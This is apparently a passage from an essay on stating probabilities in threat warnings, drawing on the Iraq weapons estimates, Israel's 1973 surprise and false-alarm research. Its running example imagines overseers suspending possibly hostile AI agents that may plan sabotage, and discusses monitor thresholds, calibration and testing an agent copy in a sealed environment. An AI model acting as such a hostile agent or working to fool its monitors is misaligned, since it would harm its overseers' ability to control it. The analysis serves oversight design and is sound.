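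In the 2007 estimate on Iraq, the analysts explained that their official practice was to use phrases such as "we cannot rule out" for an unlikely or even remote event whose consequences made it worth mentioning. It is right to mention such events, but the phrase covers both a 1 per cent chance and a 15 per cent chance. Readers learn that the analysts thought the danger bad enough to report, but without the probability they can't decide for themselves. A sentence such as "There is about a 2 per cent chance, which we mention because it would cut off the army's supplies" would give readers both the probability and the reason for the warning.

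The choice between two accurate phrases can influence whether readers act. Kent noticed that a 30 per cent chance of something important is highly significant, but that "it is improbable" makes it sound negligible. If two analysts both put the chance of an attack at 30 per cent, the one who wants action can write that there is "a real chance" of an attack, and the one who doesn't can write that an attack is "unlikely". Dhami and colleagues note that readers may take such terms as implicit policy recommendations, even when the analyst intends none. An intended recommendation is almost impossible to prove afterwards, because the wording was accurate.

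Readers can also mistake a justified warning for a high estimate. In October 2005, researchers asked people about to attend a meeting on bird flu for the probability that the H5N1 virus would begin to spread efficiently between humans within three years. Most of the public health experts put it at around 10 per cent, while the technology experts gave higher figures. *Communicating Uncertainty* suggests that the technology experts had seen how worried the health experts were and assumed that the probability was high. But the health experts had good reason to worry at 10 per cent, since they expected the disease to kill about 15 per cent of those who caught it. The press covered the virus at length without giving the probability. When no pandemic came, anyone who had taken the experts' concern to mean a 70 per cent chance had grounds to call them alarmist.

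## Do intelligence services exaggerate threats?

Anyone who accuses intelligence services of threat inflation could mean that they overstate how probable a threat is, that they overstate how severe it is, or that they set a low action threshold and present the result as a finding. Suppose again that there is a 12 per cent chance that the payroll agent is hostile, and that the overseer's threshold is 40 per cent. Someone who wants the agent stopped could

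- report a 45 per cent chance of hostility
- report the 12 per cent correctly but put the possible loss at £400,000 instead of £100,000, which lowers the threshold to 10 per cent
- decide privately that 12 per cent is enough, and report that the agent is hostile.

Better evidence can show that an estimate of a threat's probability or harm is wrong. It helps less when someone reports a threat as fact because it met the threshold for a warning. That person may have a good reason to act, and will defend the claim by pointing to the danger.

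Trevor Thrall and Jane Kellett Cramer, who edited a 2009 book on threat inflation since the attacks of 11 September 2001, define the term as an attempt by elites to create more concern than a disinterested analysis would justify. Their definition leaves out honest mistakes, which mislead the public just as much. It also assumes that analysis can determine the right amount of concern, but two disinterested people who agree on a threat's probability may still disagree about how much harm is at stake.

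### The one percent doctrine

In *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), the journalist Ron Suskind describes how US vice president Dick Cheney reacted in November 2001 to reports that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. Cheney said that if there was a 1 per cent chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain. He added that he was talking about the response, not the analysis.

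A 1 per cent threshold for acting is easy to defend here, since a missed nuclear attack would be far more than 99 times as bad as a needless trip to Pakistan by the director of the CIA, which was one of the responses. But treating a 1 per cent chance as a certainty goes further than setting a low threshold. If an attack would do 1,000 units of harm and a response would prevent it, the response is worth up to 10 units when the chance of attack is 1 per cent. It is worth up to 1,000 when the attack is certain. The doctrine could therefore justify a response with drawbacks 100 times as great as the risk warrants.

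Treating unlikely threats as certain wastes more money as the number of threats grows. If a government faces 100 unrelated threats, each with a 1 per cent chance of being real, on average one will be. Spending 5 units on each would cost 500 and prevent an average of 1,000 units of harm. Spending 50 on each would be well worth it if they were all certain, but here it would cost 5,000 for the same benefit. Because the government would be treating every threat as certain, it also couldn't compare probabilities to decide which to deal with first. Responses carry risks too. If invading a country has a 1 per cent chance of starting a catastrophic war, the doctrine would treat that war as certain, which gives the government as much reason to stay out as to invade.

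Cheney at least separated the analysis from the response. In August 2002, however, he told a veterans' convention that there was "no doubt" that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. He may have believed it, but his listeners couldn't tell whether he was describing the evidence or his view that waiting for more evidence was too dangerous.

### The October 2002 estimate on Iraq

In September 2002, with Congress about to vote on a war, several senators asked for a formal estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. The agencies wrote one in three weeks, though such estimates usually take months. The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* reprints the summary that the White House declassified in 2003. The agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Most of them thought Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme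 and would probably have a nuclear weapon by the end of the decade. They had only moderate confidence that it didn't have one yet but was likely to by 2007 to 2009.

On 4 October 2002 the CIA published an unclassified paper, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*. Its key judgments follow the classified ones closely but omit many of the doubts.

| Subject | Classified key judgments | Public key judgments |
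|---|---|---|
| Making chemical agents again | "We assess that" Iraq has begun | Iraq has begun |
| Gaps in the evidence | The agencies judge that they see only part of Iraq's efforts, and lack specific information on many key aspects | Iraq "hides large portions" of its efforts |
| Rebuilding the nuclear programme | "Most agencies" think so; the State Department's dissent follows | "Most analysts" think so |
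| Drones for biological attack | Probably; Air Force intelligence disagrees | "Most analysts" think probably |
| Attacking the United States | Iraq appears to be holding back for now; low confidence about what it would do if desperate | Not mentioned |

Replacing "most agencies" with "most analysts" concealed the State Department intelligence bureau's formal refusal to endorse the nuclear judgment. A reader might have pictured only a few doubters scattered through the government. The bureau thought that Iraq wanted nuclear weapons and might be rebuilding its programme, but that the evidence didn't make a compelling case. The agencies mainly disagreed about aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. Most thought the tubes were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, whose specialists knew most about centrifuges, thought they probably weren't, and the State Department's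 bureau thought artillery rockets were far more likely. Elsewhere in the public paper, the CIA said that some specialists believed the tubes were for conventional weapons, but didn't say which departments those specialists worked for.

The public version also left out the context for its figures. The agencies had admitted to having "little specific information" about Iraq's chemical stockpile before estimating it at 100 to 500 tonnes. According to Kerr in *Contrasting Views on Iraq's WMD*, the public version read that Iraq "probably has stocked a few hundred metric tons". The most serious omission for the public was the judgment that Iraq was holding back from attacks on the United States, because people deciding whether to support a war needed to know how likely Iraq was to use its weapons as well as whether it had any.

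Yet restoring every dissent wouldn't have corrected the main error, because none of the dissenters disputed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Inspectors found no stockpiles of either after the invasion, but the agencies had made the claim without qualification even in the classified summary. A CIA biological weapons analyst says in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate* that "we assess that Baghdad has" would have been more accurate than "Baghdad has". A CIA nuclear analyst regretted that a statement about Iraq seeking uranium in Africa had no caveat. The State Department's intelligence bureau had called those claims "highly dubious", but its objection appeared in an annex on page 84. One of the bureau's analysts pointed out that many readers look only at the key judgments.

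A wrong assessment doesn't prove that the analysts were careless. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) says that skilled and meticulous analysis can still reach a completely wrong answer. The committee's complaint, as Kerr (2004) reports in *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, was that the main judgments "either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence reporting".

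Analysts can overstate a case by explaining away a lack of evidence. The agencies attributed the gaps in what they knew to Iraqi concealment, which was reasonable given that Iraq had hidden weapons programmes before 1991. But an unsuccessful search can't make weapons more likely, because a search is at least as likely to find nothing when there are no weapons as when they are well hidden. If concealment is good, the result is still evidence against the weapons, though very weak evidence. Suppose an analyst starts with an 80 per cent chance that Iraq has weapons, and a search would miss hidden weapons 90 per cent of the time. After an unsuccessful search, the chance should fall to 78 per cent.

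### What the inquiries concluded

The Senate committee's 2004 inquiry put most of the blame for the estimate on the agencies. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq 'Failures' Condemned* reports the committee's finding that groupthink had left CIA analysts unable to consider that Iraq might have dismantled its programmes. *Report Says CIA Distorted Iraq Data* (Priest, 2004) describes the committee's charge that the CIA's public paper exaggerated and distorted evidence the agency had given Congress days earlier. The committee did not consider the rush the main cause, because it thought more time might have removed some minor inaccuracies but would not have changed the conclusions of most analysts it interviewed.

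It is harder to establish whether politicians pushed the analysts towards those conclusions. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, read the 2004 report as offering no evidence that political influence had shaped the analysis. Three Democrats on the committee objected that the report had played down the pressure on analysts. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) compares the estimate with earlier ones and concludes that the shift between them suggests undue influence but doesn't prove it. Analysts who know what their government wants may reach those conclusions without being told to, and interviews are a poor way to detect that.

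The committee's second report, in 2008, examined the politicians' own statements. It found that much of what they had said about weapons matched the intelligence they had, though they often left out disagreements within it. Their suggestions of a partnership between Iraq and al-Qaeda did not match the intelligence. The Arms Control Association's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe* stresses that some of the inaccurate statements did not come from the agencies' judgments. Four Republican members rejected the report and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate war report rebukes Bush, Cheney*, accused the Democrats of having "cherry-picked information and distorted policymakers' statements".

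The exaggeration had more than one source. The analysts overstated the probability that Iraq had weapons, the public paper left out doubts that the analysts had recorded, and politicians made claims about al-Qaeda that the agencies hadn't supported. Better-calibrated analysts would have corrected only the first of these, although the case for war depended on it most.

### From one error to the opposite one

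American agencies had made a large overestimate before Iraq. In the late 1950s, they thought the Soviet Union might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the supposed "missile gap". By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, the agencies had cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25.

Later in the 1960s they made the opposite mistake and underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would build. Critics demanded a tougher view, and in 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, write a competing assessment. Team B got several things badly wrong. For instance, it found no evidence that the Soviet Union had a new system for detecting submarines, but suggested that the system might already exist undetected.

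Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, call this pattern accountability ping-pong. Agencies get the blame for missing a threat, then for raising a false alarm, and each scandal pushes them towards the opposite error. The 2002 estimate on Iraq is an example. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors had discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme was further along than the agencies had believed, and in 2001 the agencies had failed to prevent the September 11 attacks. Analysts therefore had strong reasons to avoid missing another threat.

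Tetlock and Mellers recommend measuring accuracy in ways that both political parties would accept. The measurements would have to distinguish a change in analysts' probability estimates from a change in the threshold for issuing a warning, because an agency that has missed a threat may be wise to lower its threshold from 20 per cent to 5, but it would be unwise to report a 5 per cent chance as 20 per cent.

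### How a threat grows between the analyst and the public

Fear of blame can also discourage officials from acting on a warning, because an official who orders a needless response may take all the blame for it, while many people share the blame for a miss. Analysts are more likely to fear a miss, since they don't pay for the response and can often explain a false alarm by saying that the enemy changed its mind. Some also have a principled reason to warn early. Analysts quoted by MITRE, an American research organisation, argue that if they wait until they are confident, policymakers will have no time to prepare. This is a good argument for a low reporting threshold, but not for raising the probability estimate.

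Summaries can exaggerate a threat even when nobody intends it. Qualifications usually come in separate clauses, which are the easiest part of a sentence to cut. Several small cuts can add up, as with the stacked caution described earlier. In the Iraq papers, each removal of "we assess that" shortened the text by three or four words. Editors are more likely to cut qualifications than evidence for a threat, because a paper about weapons programmes has to keep its main claims.

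Quoting estimates selectively can exaggerate a threat even if every agency reports honestly. Suppose five agencies estimate a probability independently, and each is as likely to be too high as too low. The highest of the five estimates will be above the true value 31 times out of 32. A politician who always quotes the highest can therefore exaggerate the threat nearly every time while citing a real estimate.

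In a 2004 article on the selling of the Iraq war, the political scientist Chaim Kaufmann argued that an American president is unusually well placed to release intelligence selectively to support the administration's case, because the executive controls secret intelligence and the public tends to defer to it on foreign policy. Kaufmann thought that the press and outside experts should have tested the administration's claims but largely failed to do so.

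Other scholars dispute parts of this account. Robert Jervis, who studied the Iraq estimate in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), thought political pressure explained little of the analysts' error. He considered their conclusion plausible on the evidence and thought better work would mainly have made the agencies less certain. Ronald Krebs and Jennifer Lobasz argued in 2007 that exaggerated evidence was not the main reason the public debate failed. They thought leading Democrats had accepted the president's account of a "war on terror" and so could not easily object. If they are right, an accurate public paper might not have stopped the war. Kaufmann's argument about selective release would still explain why people believed things the agencies doubted.

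### Measuring the accuracy of forecasts

Famous failures can't show whether services usually exaggerate, because people investigate failures and seldom look back at routine successes. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, avoided this problem by scoring nearly everything that one office produced. The forecasts came from reports that 15 Canadian government analysts wrote on the Middle East and Africa between March 2005 and December 2011. In the internal versions, the analysts gave their forecasts numerical probabilities. One analyst judged it very unlikely, or 1 in 10, that either of two countries would decide to launch a war within six months. Outside experts then determined what had happened, and 1,514 forecasts had clear outcomes.

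The analysts correctly predicted whether the event would happen in 94 per cent of cases, counting a probability above 50 per cent as a prediction that it would and 50 or below as a prediction that it wouldn't. Their calibration errors were mostly underconfidence, meaning their probabilities were too close to 50 per cent. The correction that best fitted the record, rounded to the office's scale, changed 75 per cent to 90 and 25 per cent to 10.

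The researchers had to leave out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because the wording was too vague to score, and about one forecast in six had no number. Including either group with middling scores made the results only slightly worse. In later work on the Canadian forecasts, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) collected 3,622 forecasts, translated the verbal probabilities of the 2,013 they could score into numbers, and again found good calibration with some underconfidence. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reviewed about a decade of this research and added that much of the accuracy disappears if readers interpret the probability words in their own way.

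Jeffrey Friedman's survey, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found the opposite. Between 2015 and 2023, he asked NATO and partner officials at four military colleges to each rate how likely 30 to 40 statements were to be true. Statements they rated 90 per cent likely were true only 57 per cent of the time. Even when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

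Both studies used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the statement was true and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and an analyst who answered "50 per cent" to everything would score 0.25.

| | Canadian analysts | Officials in Friedman's survey |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Forecasts in their own field | Mostly facts from many fields |
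| Process | Written work, reviewed by managers and often by colleagues | Quick individual answers |
| Brier score | 0.074 | 0.280 |
| Main error | Underconfidence | Overconfidence |

The average official would have scored better by giving 50 per cent every time, which earns a score of 0.25 (lower is better). Reading for two minutes about earlier participants' overconfidence improved the average from 0.291 to 0.274, which was still worse than 0.25.

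The results are compatible because the studies measured different things. The officials gave first impressions, often on subjects outside their own work, and most had never had feedback of this kind. The Canadian forecasts were closer to an organisation's product. Friedman suggests that most officials may be overconfident by instinct, and that the Canadian office overcorrected for this tendency. Mandel and Barnes offer a similar explanation, that the analysts they studied had to defend each forecast to sceptical managers and readers.

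The difficulty of the questions may also matter. In the Canadian magazine Policy Options, Mandel concedes that it is hard to be overconfident when you are right most of the time. But easy questions can't be the whole explanation, because the Canadian analysts were more underconfident on the harder forecasts and on those that mattered more to policy. The difference between facts and forecasts doesn't explain the contrast either, because Friedman included 2,546 forecasts, and the officials were even more overconfident about those.

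One Canadian office may also be unusual. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) covers 99 forecasts from 41 reports by US analysts. According to Friedman's summary, the forecasts were overconfident on some subjects, underconfident on others, and poorly calibrated overall.

### Is there a lean towards alarm?

When an attack seems unlikely, overconfident people give it too low a probability and underconfident people give it too high a one. In Friedman's survey, statements that officials rated 10 per cent likely were true 32 per cent of the time. In the Canadian forecasts, events that analysts gave a 25 per cent chance happened closer to 10 per cent of the time. If both groups had been judging attacks, the officials would have understated the danger and the analysts would have exaggerated it. These errors matter because even a low probability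 is usually enough to justify acting against a grave threat.

Friedman did find one consistent bias, which was that people tended to overestimate the probability of whichever statement they were shown. For 280 questions, half the participants rated the probability of a statement and the other half rated its opposite, for example that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, or the reverse. The two average answers should add up to 100 per cent, but overall they came to 110, and they exceeded 100 for 244 of the 280 questions.

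Friedman thinks this may contribute to threat inflation, and the aluminium tubes show how it could. Analysts who ask only whether the tubes are for centrifuges will probably put the chance too high. If they also have to give probabilities for rockets and for other uses, and make the figures add up to 100%, the bias has less effect. The bias is towards answering "yes", whether or not the question is about a threat, so officials asked for the chance that Iraq had disarmed would presumably have put that too high as well. An agency whose questions are nearly all about threats would therefore overstate the danger.

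The Canadian forecasts show no such tendency. The average forecast probability was within one percentage point of the share of events that happened. This doesn't show whether the analysts exaggerated threats either, because many of the forecasts were that something would not happen, and Mandel and Barnes didn't separate threatening events from harmless or welcome ones. If an office overestimated the probability of threatening events and underestimated the probability of welcome ones, the errors could cancel out in the average.

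Research on nuclear programmes comes closer to a direct test, since a foreign bomb is clearly a threat. In *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, Miller (2021) examined close to 200 American assessments, made between 1957 and 1966, of whether other countries intended to build nuclear weapons. About 80 per cent of those he could test were correct, and they improved from highly inaccurate in the late 1950s to highly accurate in the 1960s. Alex Bollfrass reports in Good Authority, a political science site, that British and American estimates of nuclear programmes were right well over 90 per cent of the time. When the agencies he studied were wrong, they were usually not alarmist enough, and since the 1960s they have underestimated a country's progress ten times as often as they have overestimated it, which makes Iraq a major exception.

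Some scholars still hold that American agencies have overpredicted the spread of nuclear weapons because they focused too much on what countries could build and too little on what they wanted. Both findings could be true, since an agency might expect too many countries to seek the bomb and still be slow to notice the progress of those that do. Bollfrass's ratio also counts every error equally, even though a single overestimate helped to start the war in Iraq, so it can't show which kind of error did more harm.

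## Do false alarms make people ignore later warnings?

In Aesop's fable, villagers who have responded to several false alarms ignore the boy's cry when the wolf comes. Officials may also start to ignore intelligence warnings after several false alarms. But even a good warning system can produce many false alarms, so we need to know how many to expect before blaming anyone for them.

The overseer of the filing agent suspends any agent with more than a 5 per cent chance of being hostile. An agent just above that threshold is harmless about 19 times in 20, so nearly all suspensions near the threshold will be false alarms, but the overseer will still be right to order them. Suppose the overseer suspends 100 agents in a year. Each suspension costs £5,000 and prevents a loss of £100,000 if the agent is hostile.

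| Estimated probability | Agents suspended | Hostile, if calibrated | Cost of suspensions | Average loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 per cent | 60 | 3.6 | £300,000 | £360,000 |
| 15 per cent | 30 | 4.5 | £150,000 | £450,000 |
| 60 per cent | 10 | 6 | £50,000 | £600,000 |

About 86 of the 100 suspensions are false alarms, yet each group of suspensions prevents more loss than it causes. Long runs of false alarms are also normal. If every alarm has a 5 per cent chance of being real, there is a slightly better than even chance that the first 13 are all false.

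A false alarm is therefore not in itself an error, and a record of 86 per cent false alerts is as consistent with a good monitor as with a bad one. To judge the monitor, the overseer needs the probability it gave for each agent. If the monitor gave 60 agents a 6 per cent chance of being hostile and none proved hostile, the overseer should suspect that the estimates were too high, because calibrated estimates would give that result only about one time in 40.

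It can also be right to ignore a warning, because acting on one makes sense only when the threat is more probable than the reader's threshold for acting. The payroll overseer, whose threshold is 40 per cent, should therefore disregard a monitor that sends bare alerts and is right 14 per cent of the time.

### Israel's spring alert in 1973

Israel in 1973 is the best-known case of a country that seems to have started ignoring warnings. On 6 October, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria attacked to regain land that Israel had taken in 1967. Reservists made up about 80 per cent of Israel's ground forces, and according to Bar-Joseph's *The 1973 Yom Kippur War* (2009), the army needed at least 48 hours' warning to mobilise them. Military intelligence, under General Eli Zeira, was responsible for that warning. Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, collected information but had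 no authority to challenge Zeira's estimates.

In April 1973 Mossad's most valuable source, Ashraf Marwan, warned that Egypt would attack in mid-May. Marwan was the son-in-law of Egypt's former president Nasser and an adviser to his successor, Anwar Sadat. According to Brookings' *Enigma*, Zeira and his head of research, Aryeh Shalev, told the cabinet that the probability of an attack was "very low". The chief of staff, David Elazar, disagreed and ordered a partial mobilisation as part of an alert called Blue-White, but no attack came.

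The Israeli colonel Chorev recalls in *Surprise Attack* (1996) that critics called the mobilisation costly and unnecessary. Zeira's standing rose. QOSHE's *How onetime rising star Eli Zeira's successive miscalculations cost his country* (2025) reports that insiders praised him as the one general who had kept his cool. After that, neither Elazar nor the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, readily challenged him.

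One month without an attack was weak grounds for trusting Zeira so much. Suppose that he had put the chance of an attack at 5 per cent and Elazar had put it at 40. Peace would have been 60 per cent likely even on Elazar's estimate, against 95 per cent on Zeira's. Someone who began the month thinking the two men equally likely to be right should have ended it putting the chance that Zeira was right at only 61 per cent. Meanwhile, Egypt had left artillery, bridging equipment and anti-aircraft missiles near the Suez Canal when its spring exercise ended.

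### The October build-up

Israel received 11 warnings of war from foreign intelligence sources that September. On the 25th, King Hussein of Jordan flew in secretly to tell the prime minister, Golda Meir, that Syria's army was in position to attack and that he thought Egypt would join. An analyst on the Jordan desk took this to mean that war was near, but Shalev called him an alarmist.

Egypt then announced an exercise along the canal for the first week of October. It called up reservists, cancelled leave and moved ammunition forward. Aerial photographs showed 850 Syrian tanks near the Golan Heights, up from 250 in the spring, and 31 batteries of anti-aircraft missiles, up from two. At a meeting on 3 October, Shalev told Meir that the Egyptian forces were there for an exercise and that the Syrian forces were reacting to a recent air battle. He rated the risk of war as low and reminded her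 that military intelligence had been right in May. She thanked him for calming her down.

On 5 October the Soviet Union began flying the families of its diplomats and advisers out of Egypt and Syria. Military intelligence circulated a review that day with a long list of signs that both countries were ready to attack. But in paragraph 40 it concluded that Egypt's view of the military balance hadn't changed, so the probability that Egypt intended to fight was low. Five of the six senior analysts who covered the two countries thought war was certain or highly likely, but none of the political or military leaders who read the review knew this.

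Before dawn on 6 October, Israel received a warning from Marwan that Egypt and Syria would attack that evening. Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out* records that he put the chance at 99 per cent, leaving 1 per cent in case Sadat changed his mind. The attack began at about two in the afternoon, about ten hours after the message reached Israel. The first reservists were just arriving at their bases, and three of the 300 tanks in the Israeli division defending the canal were in position. About 600 Israeli soldiers died in the first 30 hours.

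### Fatigue or a fixed theory?

Some accounts blame earlier false alarms for the failure to foresee the 1973 Arab-Israeli War. The CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013) notes that Sadat had repeatedly "cried wolf" over the previous two years by threatening war, and had declared 1971 the "year of decisions" but made no decision. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* describes how Egypt had held yearly exercises near the canal since the late 1960s so that Israeli analysts would come to see a surge of troops as routine.

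Some of this disbelief was reasonable. If Egypt gathers troops every autumn whether or not it plans a war, gathering troops is weak evidence of war. But the exercises were no reason to discount signs that had not appeared in earlier years, such as the Soviet evacuation or the extra Syrian tanks.

The other explanation is "the conception", the Israeli name for a theory that Egypt wouldn't attack until it could neutralise Israel's air force, and that Syria wouldn't attack without Egypt. The theory rested largely on Marwan's reports that Sadat was waiting for long-range bombers and Scud missiles. Marwan later reported that Sadat had changed his mind and would settle for a short advance across the canal, which Egypt's existing anti-aircraft missiles could protect. Egypt also received Scuds in August, according to Brookings, but military intelligence didn't revise its estimate.

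Most of the evidence suggests that the theory was the main cause of the bad estimate. Months before the Blue-White alert, Zeira was already calling an Egyptian attack illogical and very improbable, in a discussion described in Israel State Archives' *December 1972*. Nearly all the specialists on Egypt and Syria expected war, though they had followed every alarm and should have been affected if repeated alarms had worn everyone down. The Agranat Commission, Israel's official inquiry, also blamed "doctrinaire adherence" to the theory.

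The false alarm in May seems to have done its damage by protecting that theory from challenge. It gave Shalev an argument to use with Meir and made Zeira's colleagues defer to him. It may also have changed Zeira's own priorities. Chorev cites the view that he had become more concerned with avoiding another expensive Blue-White than with his main duty. If so, he let the cost of a false alarm lower his estimate. This is the opposite of raising a probability out of caution, but both hide the same kind of judgment from the people who should make it.

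Israel could have mobilised its reserves even with a low estimate of the chance of war. INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* points out that Elazar put the regular army on high alert on 5 October although Zeira thought war extremely unlikely. Elazar was treating the estimate and the decision separately. But he and Dayan underestimated how badly the regular army would struggle until the reserves arrived, so being attacked before the call-up seemed less harmful to them than it was. If they had judged a surprise attack to be 49 times as bad as a needless call-up, a 2 per cent chance of war would have been enough to justify mobilising. According to JTA's *Elazar Defends Army's Conduct of War*, Elazar said after the war that the fighting would have looked very different if Israel had called up the reserves a day or two earlier.

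With a threshold that low, Egypt could have made Israel mobilise just by holding an exercise. Chorev accepts that more frequent warnings might dull people's reactions and would be expensive for the economy, but he thinks Israel is too exposed to risk waiting. He may be right about Israel, where a few hours decided who held the front line. A country with more land between its border and its cities could accept a higher threshold.

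### When a warning prevents the attack

The May alert may not have been a false alarm in the ordinary sense. According to QOSHE, Sadat had intended to attack that month but postponed at the request of Syria's president, who needed time to absorb new Soviet weapons. The CIA refers instead to negotiations that had "seemingly averted" an attack. Chorev writes that the crisis wasn't part of Sadat's plan. If Sadat did mean to fight, Zeira was right about May for the wrong reason, and his colleagues could infer little about October from his success.

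None of these accounts says that Israel's mobilisation stopped the attack. In other cases, though, an enemy may call off an attack because the other side has prepared for it, which makes a successful warning look like a false alarm.

Judging warnings by their outcomes can make a warning system fail, because the response to a warning may prevent the attack. Suppose analysts issue 100 warnings, each with a 20 per cent chance of an attack if nobody responds. The government responds every time, and half of the would-be attackers give up. There are 10 attacks instead of 20, so the analysts appear to have overstated the danger twofold. If they lower their estimates to 10 per cent to match, and the government acts only above 15 per cent, it will stop responding and attacks will go back up to 20.

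To avoid this, analysts can state the probability of an attack if nobody responds, and record what was done. Afterwards they need evidence of what the enemy intended, such as captured plans or defectors' testimony. Without it, they could excuse any bad estimate by saying that the warning had worked. Overseers of AI agents face the same difficulty, since a suspended agent can't carry out any sabotage it planned. But they are in a better position than Israel was, because they can often search the agent's files or run a copy of it in a sealed environment to see what it would have done.

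### Experiments and field studies

In experiments described in his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*, the Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz threatened volunteers with painful electric shocks and then cancelled the threat. Each false alarm reduced their trust in the warnings, according to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*. But losing some trust doesn't always change what people do. If a reader's threshold for acting is a 10 per cent chance of danger, they should still act when their estimate falls from 60 to 30 per cent.

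People don't always use thresholds in this way. In 1995 James Bliss and his colleagues gave students a task interrupted by alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were genuine, depending on the group. Most students responded to alarms at roughly the rate at which they were genuine. Suppose that 25 of every 100 alarms are real, that they can't be told apart from the false ones, and that a miss is nine times as bad as a needless response. It is then best to respond to all 100. Someone who responds to a random 25 will miss about 19 of the 25 real threats.

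Katharina Hembach-Stunden and her colleagues tested seasonal weather forecasts in an online experiment published in 2023. Over ten rounds, participants decided how many points to spend on protection against an extreme season. Participants whose forecasts often raised false alarms spent less than those with more accurate forecasts. Participants whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons spent more, whether or not the forecast gave a warning, because they no longer trusted forecasts of a safe season. If a service reduces false alarms by missing more threats, people may therefore stop trusting it when it gives no warning.

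Tornadoes provide the largest body of evidence outside the laboratory. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. In a 2009 study of tornadoes between 1986 and 2004, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared areas with different shares of false alarms, controlling for other influences on casualties. They estimated 12 to 29 per cent more deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more injuries where the share was one standard deviation higher. But the study didn't observe how people responded to warnings, and places with many false alarms may also differ in ways that the researchers couldn't measure.

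Later work is less consistent. In a 2019 study, JungKyu Rhys Lim and his colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States and found that they were very bad at estimating how often their local warnings were false. People in areas with many false alarms still reported some of the highest rates of taking shelter. A 2015 review quoted in Nautilus found that much of the research on hurricanes, tornadoes and floods showed no sign that false alarms changed how households behaved. Also in 2015, however, Joseph Trainor and his colleagues reported that Americans in counties with more false tornado alarms were less likely to protect themselves.

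Different methods may explain part of the disagreement. People may tell a survey that they took shelter when they didn't, and casualty figures don't show why someone was in the open. It is also hard to see how the false-alarm rate could change residents' behaviour if they don't know how often warnings are false, unless they react to a few alarms they remember rather than to the overall record.

The cause of a false alarm probably also matters. A false tornado warning usually follows a real storm, so people can see why forecasters were worried. Carnation, Washington, had eight false alarms in four years from a siren meant to warn of a dam failure. In the first, in July 2020, a crew working on the system set it off by accident, and a recorded voice told residents that the dam had failed. The mayor drove to the evacuation site each time the siren sounded and found nobody else coming. One resident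 said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. She had good reason, since the false alarms carried no information about the dam, but waiting might kill her if the dam did fail, because a failure could send a nine-metre wave towards the town.

Not everyone becomes more complacent after a false alarm. In January 2018, people in Hawaii received a mistaken alert about an incoming ballistic missile, and the correction took 38 minutes. In a later survey, at least one person said he could never trust the state's emergency agency again, while others said they would be more willing to take precautions next time. Staff at a senior centre in Carnation say the false alarms there taught them how to evacuate.

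In hospitals, the number of alarms is a more immediate problem. In a 2015 study, Christopher Bonafide and his colleagues used video to time how quickly nurses at a children's hospital went to a patient when a monitor sounded. About 87 per cent of the alarms in intensive care, and 99 per cent of those on an ordinary ward, needed no action. The more such alarms a nurse had faced in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next one. Workload could explain some of this delay, because a nurse with several noisy monitors may be busy.

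### Does it help to state the probability?

The best direct test is an experiment that Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn published in 2015. Participants decided each day whether to salt a town's roads. Salting used part of their budget, but they paid a large penalty if they didn't salt and the temperature fell below freezing. They saw a forecast of the overnight low and a computer's recommendation, and the researchers varied how often its advice to salt was a false alarm. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, while slightly lowering the rate made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast made people follow the advice more often and make better decisions.

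This makes sense if people ignore warnings partly because they can't tell a strong one from a weak one. Someone who sees only the word "treat" has to judge tonight's warning by how the last ten turned out. If the warning also gives a probability of 30 per cent, they know that the roads will probably stay clear and have no reason to feel deceived when that happens. A false alarm at 5 per cent shouldn't do much to reduce their trust in the forecaster, and it shouldn't make them take a 70 per cent warning less seriously the following week.

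The experiment involved pretend roads and small stakes, so it can't show that an official would stay alert through years of real mobilisations. Probabilities also help only if they vary with the evidence. If a monitor labels every alert "5 per cent", readers will soon ignore the number. Readers also need to accept in advance that if they act at 5 per cent, most of their actions will prove unnecessary. An overseer who has agreed to about 19 needless suspensions for each necessary one is less likely to stop acting on alerts after the tenth needless one.

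Israeli officials experimented with numerical odds in 1975, but a number would have been of limited use in 1973 because Zeira would presumably have given a very low one. A report that also gave each analyst's estimate would have been more useful, because it would have shown Meir and Dayan that five of the six specialists disagreed with the official view. They might still have trusted Zeira, but they would have known to ask about the disagreement.

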